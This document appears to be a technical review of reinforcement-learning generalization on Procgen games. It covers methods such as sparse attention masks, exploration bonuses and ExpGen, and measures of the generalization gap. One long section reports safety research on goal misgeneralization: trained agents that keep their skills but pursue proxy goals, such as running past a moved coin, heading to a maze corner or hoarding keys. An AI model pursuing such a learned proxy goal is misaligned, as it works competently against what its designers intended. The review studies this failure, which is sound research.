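D_own measures how much the first agent's action probabilities change when its policy receives the second agent's features. D_other measures the same change for the second agent. The first agent adds D_own − D_other to its PPO loss, so it learns to keep its own actions stable while disturbing the other agent's. The second agent does the same. Xie and Zhang expect a policy that withstands this disturbance to depend on what the images mean rather than on incidental details.

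They tested eight games on the hard setting, with 500 training levels, 50 million steps and three runs. The average return on held-out levels was 2.87 for PPO, 2.53 for DAAC, and 5.45 and 5.51 for the two adversarial agents. These figures are averages over all of training, so an agent can score well by learning quickly even if it doesn't end up playing better. BigFish and FruitBot account for about 70% of the gain, while both adversarial agents did worse than PPO in CaveFlyer and about the same in Dodgeball. The PPO baseline also looks weak, since it averaged 4.6 in CoinRun, where a blind agent gets 5.

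Xie and Zhang support the method with a proof that the held-out return can't fall below the training return by more than

(2 · r_max / (1 − γ)) · (1 − M),

where r_max is the largest reward and M is the probability that a randomly drawn level is one of the training levels. With 500 levels out of four billion, M is practically zero. In CoinRun, the bound then allows a drop of 20,000 points in a game worth 10, so it says almost nothing about Procgen.

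### Masks that have to generalize too

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these methods share a weakness. The part of the network that removes information is itself trained on a few hundred levels, and nobody knows what it will remove from an unfamiliar image. In input masking, for example, one network computes a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the policy receives the image multiplied by those numbers. Each number can depend on the whole image, so a strange background could distort the mask everywhere, including around the player.

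Horsch and colleagues put the mask inside the policy network instead. Their network turns the image into tokens, each of which describes one patch and its position, and attention layers then pass information between pairs of tokens. For each pair, the network decides whether to keep the connection by looking at those two tokens only. In the first layer, a strange patch in one corner therefore can't affect the connection between two patches elsewhere. Tokens in later layers may already combine several patches, so the network also has to keep the number of connections low. It counts the paths from the input to the output and adds the loss

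L_mask = (α − active paths / possible paths)²,

with α = 0.05, which trains the policy to use about 5% of the possible paths.

The table shows mean returns over ten runs for six of the study's ten games, after training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. All columns except the last are for held-out levels.

| Game | Ordinary PPO | Attention, no mask | Attention, input mask | Sparse masks | Sparse masks, training levels |
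|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.4 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| Chaser | 6.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Heist | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Maze | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

The sparse masks brought large gains in BigFish, Dodgeball and Chaser, but much of this came from learning the games better. In BigFish, they raised the training return by 12.1 points over unmasked attention and the held-out return by 10.3, so the gap between training and held-out returns widened.

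Input masking did worse than no mask on held-out levels in six of the ten games, mostly by small amounts. In Maze it raised the training return and lowered the held-out return, as Horsch and colleagues would predict if the mask failed on new images. In CoinRun, Chaser and Leaper it lowered both returns, so masks failing on new levels can't be the whole explanation there.

Maze and Heist barely benefit from sparse masks, and both still have a gap of more than 4 points. Horsch and colleagues expected this for Maze, because choosing a move in a maze requires looking at nearly all of it, whereas Dodgeball mostly requires attention to the player's surroundings.

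### When the layout identifies the level

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) use the difficulty with mazes to argue against relying on invariance. They consider a version of Maze in which the walls and the cheese are invisible, so the agent sees only the mouse's position. Almost nothing in such an image distinguishes one level from another, but an agent with memory can still overfit. It tries to move, notices where it gets stuck, works out which training maze it must be in and follows the route it memorized for that maze. When they trained such an agent on 128 mazes, it solved 85% of them but did no better than a random policy on new mazes.

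The experiment shows that removing information from the images doesn't prevent memorization. It is weaker evidence against level-independent features, because the best move depends on the walls, which a good representation is supposed to keep.

The problem remains even when the walls are visible. Two mazes can look identical around the mouse but have the cheese down the left corridor in one and the right corridor in the other. A policy can choose correctly in both only if its features distinguish them. Features that distinguish every pair of training mazes also identify each maze, so the policy can still memorize a route for each one instead of learning to find a path, even if it ignores irrelevant details such as wall colour.

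### Exploring more during training

If better features can't solve the problem, more varied experience might. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents fail on new levels partly because they explored too little of the old ones. (This is a different Jiang from the one who developed prioritized level replay.)

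The simplest example is an open 5-by-5 grid. During training, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and receives a reward of 2 for reaching the bottom-right corner and a penalty of 0.04 for each move that doesn't reach it. It soon learns the path along the bottom row and then has little reason to go anywhere else. In the test, it starts in the top-left corner.

They compared two agents that keep a separate value for each move in each cell, so neither agent could overfit to images or features. One agent usually makes the move with the highest value and occasionally makes a random one. The other adds a bonus to the value of moves it has rarely tried in that cell, using the same kind of formula UCB-DrAC uses to choose augmentations. Both agents learned the best route from the training corner, but only the one with the bonus reliably found the best route from the new corner.

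The test moved the starting point within a familiar grid, and the agent could have visited every cell during training. It is therefore evidence that exploration prepares an agent for unusual positions, but it did not include new layouts. Jiang and colleagues think unusual positions matter in Procgen because small mistakes on a new level soon lead an agent into situations it rarely met in training.

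An agent that learns from images can't count its visits to each state, so their method for Procgen, EDE, estimates uncertainty instead. It learns several predictions of the return side by side, and each prediction is a range of possible returns, not a single number. This lets it separate two reasons for being unsure. Suppose some training levels begin with the same view, and going right leads to a return of 0 in half of them and 10 in the rest. With enough experience, every predictor learns the range "0 or 10". They all agree, and trying the move again teaches the agent nothing. If the agent has never entered a certain corridor of a maze, one predictor may expect 0 and another 10. This disagreement shrinks with experience, so the corridor is worth exploring. EDE picks the action with the highest

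Q(s, a) + φ · σ(s, a),

where σ measures only the disagreement between predictors. Parallel copies of the agent use different values of φ, so some of them keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy.

On the easy setting, with five runs per game, EDE's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) was more than double that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. EDE beat PPO and IDAAC on that measure and on the median, and roughly matched IDAAC on the plain mean. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty seems to matter, because two methods that explored wherever total uncertainty was high did worse than a basic Q-learning agent. But Jiang and colleagues compare returns only on held-out levels and acknowledge that exploration also speeds up training, so the results don't show how much of the gain is specific to new levels.

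### Uncertainty in a fully visible maze

However well an agent explores its training levels, it will meet new levels where it can't be sure what to do. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty changes which policy is best. In Procgen's Maze, the image shows the whole layout, so a perfect player could in principle always work out the best move. But many policies fit 200 training mazes perfectly and disagree about the next one, so the agent has to act in a new maze as if part of it were hidden.

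Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, a partially observed decision problem in which the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge. Let P(M|D) be the probability that M is the true decision problem, given the training data D. The return to expect at test time is then

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M|D).

The policy that maximizes this average can differ from the best policy for any single M. The paper illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. Reading the map always works in the training zoos, so the robot learns to do that. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. If the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is the better policy in new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

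A junction in a maze shows why the best policy may be partly random. Suppose that, judging from the training mazes, the cheese is on the left with probability 0.7. The corridor without the cheese is a dead end, and a mouse that enters it walks back to the junction.

- A policy without memory that always goes left finds the cheese 70% of the time. Otherwise it walks into the same dead end until time runs out, because the junction looks the same every time.
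- A policy that goes left with probability q takes 0.7 · (1 − q)/q + 0.3 · q/(1 − q) wrong turns on average. The best choice is q ≈ 0.60, with 0.92 wrong turns, and given enough time the mouse always finds the cheese.
- A policy with memory tries left and then right, and takes 0.3 wrong turns on average.

The best random policy chooses each direction in proportion to the square root of its probability of being correct, so the ratio here is √0.7 to √0.3. Ghosh and colleagues derived this rule for an agent that labels pictures of clothing and can guess again after a mistake. When they trained an ordinary Q-learning agent on that task, it repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended.

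An agent's randomness has to match its uncertainty. It should go straight for the cheese in a maze like those it knows and try different directions in a maze that confuses it. PPO's entropy bonus encourages randomness everywhere, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that such general-purpose randomness can fail badly.

The LEEP method trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for straying from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time. Averaging the four policies, which would mean going left 70% of the time in this example, worked less well.

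In tests on four games, LEEP did better than PPO on held-out levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about equally well in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's held-out return dropped below that of its untrained starting policy, while LEEP's did not. Zisselman and colleagues later ran LEEP on all 16 games, and it scored below PPO in 13 of them. In StarPilot, LEEP scored 3.2 on held-out levels, compared with 24.9 for PPO. Its training return was only 5.3, so it had hardly learned the game.

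### Exploring when the agents disagree

Random moves are also a slow way to search a maze. A mouse that steps forward or back at random needs about 100 moves, on average, to leave a dead-end corridor ten cells long, while a mouse that follows the wall needs ten.

Zisselman and colleagues therefore train a separate policy to explore. It never receives the game's own reward. At each step it gets

r(s) = log ‖s − s′‖,

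where s is the current image, s′ is the second most similar image from earlier in the same episode, and both are shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels. The reward is high when the mouse reaches a place unlike those it has already visited. The policy has a memory, and it learns to avoid the cheese, because reaching it ends the episode.

This exploration skill transferred well. With 200 training mazes, the explorer scored 1.7% lower on new mazes than on training mazes, while an agent trained on the game's reward scored 38.8% lower. In a separate set of runs, the explorer's loss was 7.7%. The loss was smaller for exploration in every game except Ninja. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the game's reward favours one route per level, which is easy to memorize, whereas exploration requires more varied behaviour. However, the percentages refer to different rewards, and even aimless movement earns some exploration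 reward, so the comparison may overstate how well exploration transfers.

An explorer alone doesn't win games, so their full method, ExpGen, combines it with ten ordinary agents that train on the game's reward. During a test, each step works like this:

1. Each of the ten agents picks an action.
2. If at least k of them agree, ExpGen takes that action.
3. Otherwise the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, about two on average.

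In Maze, k is 6, so if the agents split five to five at a junction, the explorer moves the mouse on, perhaps to a spot where most of the agents choose the right direction.

ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 56% for PPO. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the explorer's actions with random ones, the figure fell to 62%, so most of the gain came from trained exploration rather than from the group of agents. Longer training did not produce a similar gain for IDAAC, whose held-out return in Maze and Jumper peaked at around 25 million steps and did not improve up to 100 million.

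### Which games favour which side

The next table gives returns on held-out levels from the comparison by Zisselman and colleagues, which used 200 training levels and ten runs per game. ExpGen can use either PPO or IDAAC to train its ten agents.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
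| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Climber | 5.4 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Exploration at test time does clearly better in Maze and Heist, and slightly better in Jumper. IDAAC scores far higher than ExpGen with PPO in BigFish and Plunder, and also higher in Climber and StarPilot. The consequences of a mistake probably explain part of this pattern. A wrong turn in Maze wastes time, but the mouse still earns 10 however late it finds the cheese, whereas a careless move in StarPilot can end the episode.

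The settings that Zisselman and colleagues chose for each game fit this explanation. They set k to 1 in StarPilot, FruitBot, BossFight, CoinRun and Leaper, so any agent's choice counts as agreement and the explorer never takes over. They also warn that exploring could be disastrous in real tasks where some actions are irreversible, and suggest that the agents should first agree on which actions are unsafe.

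When it uses IDAAC's agents, ExpGen keeps nearly all of its advantage in Maze and Heist and matches IDAAC in BigFish and Plunder. The two remedies therefore seem to correct different faults, and researchers can use both.

Dodgeball is one of the games where better features help. Every method in this comparison failed there, and Zisselman and colleagues wondered whether it needed a completely different approach, but the hyperbolic agents had already reached 7.1 and the sparse masks later reached 11.0. Small differences between papers mean little, since plain PPO scored 4.7, 5.6 and 6.5 in Maze in three of these studies. The Dodgeball gains are large by comparison, because PPO's return there was about 2 in all three.

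ExpGen gets a higher return in Maze by detecting when its ten reward-seeking agents disagree and moving the mouse somewhere else. These are ordinary PPO agents, and each alone would still fail in many new levels, so the higher return doesn't mean that they learned to solve new mazes.

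## The safety reading: capable agents that learned the wrong goal

An agent may play a new level skilfully but get a low return because it heads for the wrong place. The remedies so far assume that a low return means the agent lacks some skill. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) altered several Procgen games to demonstrate this failure in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They published an expanded version in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Langosco as first author, and the failure is now called goal misgeneralization.

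### Two ways to fail in a new setting

Langosco and colleagues distinguish between capability failure and goal misgeneralization. In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently and dies, gets stuck or moves aimlessly. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. This can happen even when the reward is correct. The agent then scores badly on the reward it was trained on, unlike an agent with a badly chosen reward, which scores well while doing something unwanted.

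"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that goal misgeneralization is more dangerous than a failure of capability. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to brake, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, and it becomes more dangerous as it improves.

Procgen is a poor place to test whether an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal does more harm than one that is merely incompetent, because in CoinRun an agent that falls into a chasm and one that runs past the coin both end with a return of 0. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence from a 3D game in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner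 that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. When they instead turned the image it saw upside down, it got stuck. In this game, competence made the outcome worse. The difference is still a matter of degree, since an incompetent system in charge of something dangerous can also do great harm.

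### Why the researchers chose Procgen

The team formed through the AI Safety Camp, which also helped fund the project. Safety researchers had already discussed this kind of failure in theory and proposed experiments on online forums, but Langosco and colleagues knew of no one who had demonstrated it. They took two of their designs from these proposals. Evan Hubinger had suggested a maze in which the goal moves after training, and Matthew Barnett had suggested a game of keys and chests.

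Demonstrating goal misgeneralization requires training levels varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves, and any change to the game produces a capability failure. The demonstration also requires a proxy goal, which earns reward in training because it coincides there with the intended goal, and a test in which the two goals require different behavior. Procgen's generators provide the variety, and their regularities, such as the coin's fixed place in CoinRun, can supply the proxy goals.

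Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on the hard setting, normally for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. That is ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues had found sufficient to close the generalization gap in almost every game, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the results.

They also suggested that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy goal if the proxy is simpler or easier to predict than the intended goal, or if progress toward it comes more often than the reward. They compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people mostly want food, friendship and love, which used to be good proxies for leaving descendants.

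### When does an agent have a goal?

Without a standard for calling a neural network's behaviour goal-directed, any failure could count as success at a strange goal. Langosco and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does, even if the network contains no explicit representation of the goal.

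The 2022 version turns this into a calculation, using a method that Orseau and colleagues had developed. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The first treats the system as an "agent" that pursues some goal R, and the second as a "device" that follows some simple rule d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ|R),

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) · p(τ|d).

The weights η give the prior probability of each goal and each rule. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its return in the test environment is low and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

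Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Every accessible cell was a possible goal. A device could see only what kind of cell lay directly ahead of it, and its rule gave one action for each kind. Both explanations allowed for some random moves, with p(τ|R) and p(τ|d) averaged over all rates of randomness from 0 to 1. The researchers then constructed four kinds of path, each from a random starting cell:

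- **Ordinary success:** the goal is in its usual cell, and the path takes the shortest route there.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the goal has moved to a random cell, but the path still leads to the old one.
- **Capability failure:** the goal is in its usual cell, but the path wanders at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the one route the agent has memorized, it follows that route to the goal.
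- **Robust success:** the goal has moved, and the path leads straight to the new cell.

The definition should cover only the misgeneralizing paths. They come from all over the grid and turn toward the same cell, which a single goal explains easily and no rule about the cell directly ahead would produce. Random wandering also earns little reward, but no goal explains it well.

The check covers only idealized paths that the researchers wrote themselves, not the behaviour of trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation is hard in large environments. For the Procgen games, the evidence therefore comes from observing the agents and counting outcomes.

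Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that applies to any learning system, not only to reinforcement learning. They also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning it would do so after a little extra training. Without that condition, an agent that never learned to recognize coins could count as misgeneralizing its goal when it lacks a skill instead.

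### CoinRun with the coin moved

In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun, then tested it on levels with the coin at a random, reachable position. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. When it did collect the coin, it often seemed to do so by accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses this result to explain how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

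The researchers then trained further agents with the coin at a random position in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. They counted how often each agent missed the coin but reached the end, and how often it died or got stuck. Goal failures became rarer as random placement became more common. The first step had a large effect: as the commenter adamShimi noted under a forum post about the project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, random placement in just 2% of levels cut goal failures to about a third. (The username jbkjr belongs to Koch.)

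The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more common. A few misplaced coins may be enough to teach the agent that running to the right doesn't always lead to the coin, but not enough to teach it how to reach a coin elsewhere. Part of the fall in goal failures may then come from agents that died or got stuck before they could run past the coin. A researcher who counted only goal failures would overestimate the improvement.

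A few unusual levels won't always be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this for an idealized version of the problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale every return to lie between 0 and 1, and call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy goal there can lose reward. If a fraction α of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce the proxy-seeking policy.

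When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels, α is at most 0.02, so ignoring the coin lowers the average reward by at most 0.2 points out of a possible 10. The agents evidently responded to a difference that small. The theorem shows only that training can produce the wrong goal. Whether it does also depends on which policies the network learns most easily.

Results from language models suggest that there is no general threshold at which a model stops relying on a proxy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that models trained to use tools by reinforcement learning can pick a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt. This habit largely disappeared only when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. In CoinRun, the agent relied on the proxy much less even when it still held in 98% of levels.

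### A replication, and a disagreement about invisible coins

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory. They averaged the results over ten training runs, testing each agent for 1,000 episodes. Their agents also ran to the end of the level and usually missed a coin in the middle, so the failure is not limited to PPO or to agents that see only one image at a time.

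In another experiment, they spread the coins in all training levels over a region at the right end, and made this region wider for some agents than for others. Spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to collect coins anywhere in it. This transfer is striking because an agent could do fairly well in training by running right and searching the last fifth of the level. The network seems to have learned what the coin looks like more easily once position no longer identified the coin exactly.

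The two teams disagree about how completely the original agent ignores the coin. Both made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent touches it by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent reached visible coins more often than invisible ones, so it responds to the coin somewhat. Shah and colleagues found nearly identical rewards in both cases and concluded that their agent collected coins only by chance. The results may differ because of the networks, the training algorithms or the number of levels available for training, which was about 100 million for Shah and colleagues. In either case, the coin has little influence compared with the agent's tendency to move right.

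### The end wall and the critic

The goal "reach the end of the level" is ambiguous in CoinRun because the end is a wall on the right, so an agent that gets there could be trying to reach the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it in all 114 trials. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there at least sometimes, so "keep moving right" describes the policy better than "reach the wall".

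The critic seems to have learned something different, since the coin made no difference to its predictions in a test on 950 images. In an episode that jbkjr and Langosco plotted, its prediction rose much more when the agent was about to reach the far wall than when the coin appeared. The policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so the two can learn different proxies even within a shared network. One episode is weak evidence that the critic's predictions depend on the wall, but the permeable-wall result is strong, because with no exceptions in 114 trials, a true exception rate above about 3% is unlikely.

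An earlier analysis by other researchers had found that a CoinRun agent, on ordinary levels, had a feature that detected coins and seemed to raise the critic's predicted value. When Koch and Langosco put the same published agent into levels where the coin had been moved, it ran past the coin, which generally no longer raised the predicted value. A feature can therefore look like evidence of the right goal on the training levels but have little effect on behaviour elsewhere.

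Jacob Hilton, who helped create Procgen, agreed in a comment that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he pointed out problems with the analysis of the critic. The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, whose images differ slightly from Procgen's, so the test changed more than the coin's position. The coin feature might also have kept some influence but become too weak for the method to select. The later test on 950 images is more direct evidence because it doesn't depend on picking out individual features.

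These results make the CoinRun agent a less clear example of goal pursuit than its fame suggests. A policy that always moves right is close to a device under the formal definition, since one simple rule explains most of its path. The agent is more than that because it can get past saws, enemies and chasms in levels it has never seen.

### Cheese in the corner

The maze experiment is harder to explain with a single rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes that always had the cheese in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The agent ignored it and went to the corner. The walls differ from maze to maze, so an agent that only moved up and right would soon get stuck. To reach the corner, the agent has to find a route through an unfamiliar maze, which is the same skill it would need to reach the cheese.

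In both games, a position and a visible object mark the goal equally well in training, and the agents learned the position. Langosco and colleagues think this is because position is simpler to act on. To see what an agent learns when position doesn't mark the goal, they trained one on mazes with a yellow line at a random place, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 89% of 102 trials, it chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour but not its shape. In the 2021 version, an agent trained to find a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

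With 102 trials, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the agent's preference is real. But repeating a test with the same agent doesn't show whether another agent would learn the same preference. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents learn to detect the goal through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Changing only the random seed used in training could reverse the preference.

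An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that looks for its goal in the green channel will detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it appears to prefer colour over shape. An agent that uses the red channel can detect both objects and may choose differently. Both agents would find the yellow line equally well in training, so no test on ordinary levels would tell them apart.

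### Preferences across many agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that the choice of proxy can be less arbitrary than this, so an agent's training may help predict its goal. They built their own mazes and trained 108 agents with PPO to reach objects of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one training goal throughout, and others switched to a new one halfway. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, running 100 episodes per pair and recording which object it reached first.

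To test whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The predictions named the right favourite in 89.7% of cases, although training had never required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. This supports the use of the word "goal" in Dennett's sense, because attributing a stable set of preferences to an agent helps to predict what it will do.

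Shape mattered more than colour in these mazes, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. The objects and colours were different, so both findings can be correct. Together with the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, they suggest that neither preference is a general property of agents trained on images. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with only one random seed, so they didn't directly measure how much the seed matters.

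They also found that an agent can still prefer an earlier goal after training on a new one. In their model, each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on a goal raises the weights of its features until the object's value reaches a fixed target. In the simplest case, with a target of 4, training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. A red plus is already worth 2, so training on it next adds only 1 to red and 1 to plus. The final weights are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for plus. The red cross is then worth 5 and the red plus 4, so the agent prefers its old goal.

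In the full model, some features gain weight faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Fitted only to agents with a single goal, the model predicted the preferences of agents that had switched goals. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order usually matters less in these mazes than in the example.

### Keys and chests

In the last of the original experiments, Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist into a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches, uses up one key for each chest it opens, and receives a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes reversed this ratio, which made half of the keys useless.

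The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and stayed there for the rest of the episode, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting a chest.

The commenter adamShimi suggested a milder interpretation, that the agent may have learned to collect all the keys first and then open all the chests. This plan wastes time but loses little reward, since a detour of 50 steps lowers the discounted value of the last chest by only about 5%. The detours alone are therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal. The episodes that ended at the inventory are better evidence, because the agent gave up reward entirely in them, but they happened only occasionally.

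### Is this just shortcut learning?

Machine-learning researchers already used the term "shortcut learning" for models that rely on a coincidence in their training data. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) applies the term to agents that play the video game Pong. The computer opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so an agent can decide where to move by watching that paddle instead of the ball. An agent that does this earns the maximum score in training but misses the ball if the opponent starts to behave differently.

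This example is hard to classify under Langosco and colleagues' distinction. The agent no longer returns the ball, which looks like a capability failure, but it may still be lining itself up perfectly with the other paddle, which looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues accept that spurious correlations cause both kinds of failure, but argue that the consequences differ. After the correlation breaks, one model does nothing useful, while another acts capably toward the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that shortcut learning usually means a shortcut in the policy, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent behaves as though it had learned a shortcut version of the reward.

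The corner-seeking mouse supports this distinction, because it has to work out a new route in every maze. The CoinRun agent supports it less well, since moving right is both its supposed goal and most of its method. Shah and colleagues blur the distinction further by counting image classifiers as examples. One classifier, trained on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, labelled any animal in snow a wolf. If detecting snow counts as a goal, almost any shortcut can be called one. Langosco and colleagues allow that a better classification may eventually replace theirs.

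Another objection is that the agents did nothing wrong. In ordinary CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward, so no amount of training could show which one the designers meant. Langosco and colleagues answer that this ambiguity is what makes the problem difficult, and that complex, realistic environments are likely to contain many such proxies. That is a fair reply about the danger, but in making it they concede that the CoinRun result shows what the network learns most easily, not a failure to use the available evidence.

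Games in which the training rewards did distinguish the two goals provide a better answer. In the altered Heist, the keys themselves never earned a reward. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, a grid world where an agent earns a point for each apple, loses one whenever a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned a point. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the game without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. The rewards in the short episodes contained enough information to identify the right goal, but preferring shields reduced the reward so little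 there that training didn't correct it.

These results don't show how often agents learn wrong goals when researchers haven't designed the task to cause it. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't prove the failure will occur in problems of practical interest. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to produce it. For a more systematic measurement, they propose varying each feature that stayed fixed during training and counting how many of these changes expose a wrong goal in testing.

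## Does the reported gap measure transfer to new levels?

The generalization gap alone doesn't measure transfer, because it changes when either the training return or the held-out return changes, and no value of it corresponds to having learned nothing. As a reference point, Keshari measures the random floor, the return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels.

Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of eight games at the easy setting. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the usual budget. Each game had six agents, three for each of two network designs. After training, each agent played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels. The random agent played the same sampled levels. Further runs in StarPilot, Heist and FruitBot lasted 25 million steps.

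### Three games in which the gap widened

| Game | Training return, 8M → 25M | Held-out return, 8M → 25M | Gap, 8M → 25M |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 → 29.98 | 18.35 → 27.87 | −0.23 → 2.11 |
| Heist | 4.42 → 6.94 | 2.88 → 3.00 | 1.54 → 3.94 |
| FruitBot | 24.10 → 26.88 | 22.89 → 20.96 | 1.22 → 5.92 |

The gap grew in all three games, but the return on held-out levels rose by half in StarPilot, stayed about the same in Heist and fell in FruitBot. So we can't tell from the gap alone whether agents got better or worse at new levels. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the table doesn't show the effect of longer training alone.

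The random floor makes the gaps easier to compare. One can ask what share of an agent's advantage over random play survives on new levels:

(held-out return − held-out floor) / (training return − training floor).

For FruitBot at 25 million steps, this ratio is (20.96 + 2.66) / (26.88 + 2.43) ≈ 0.81. The plus signs are there because random play scores below zero in FruitBot. For Heist, the ratio is (3.00 − 3.15) / (6.94 − 3.54) ≈ −0.04. On new levels, the FruitBot agents kept about four fifths of their advantage over random play and the Heist agents kept none, although FruitBot has the larger raw gap.

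One method can also have a larger gap than another and still perform better on new levels. In BigFish, Raileanu and Fergus report returns of 9.2 on training levels and 3.7 on held-out levels for PPO, compared with 19.9 and 11.2 for phasic policy gradient. Phasic policy gradient has the larger gap (8.7 versus 5.5), but its held-out return is about three times as high.

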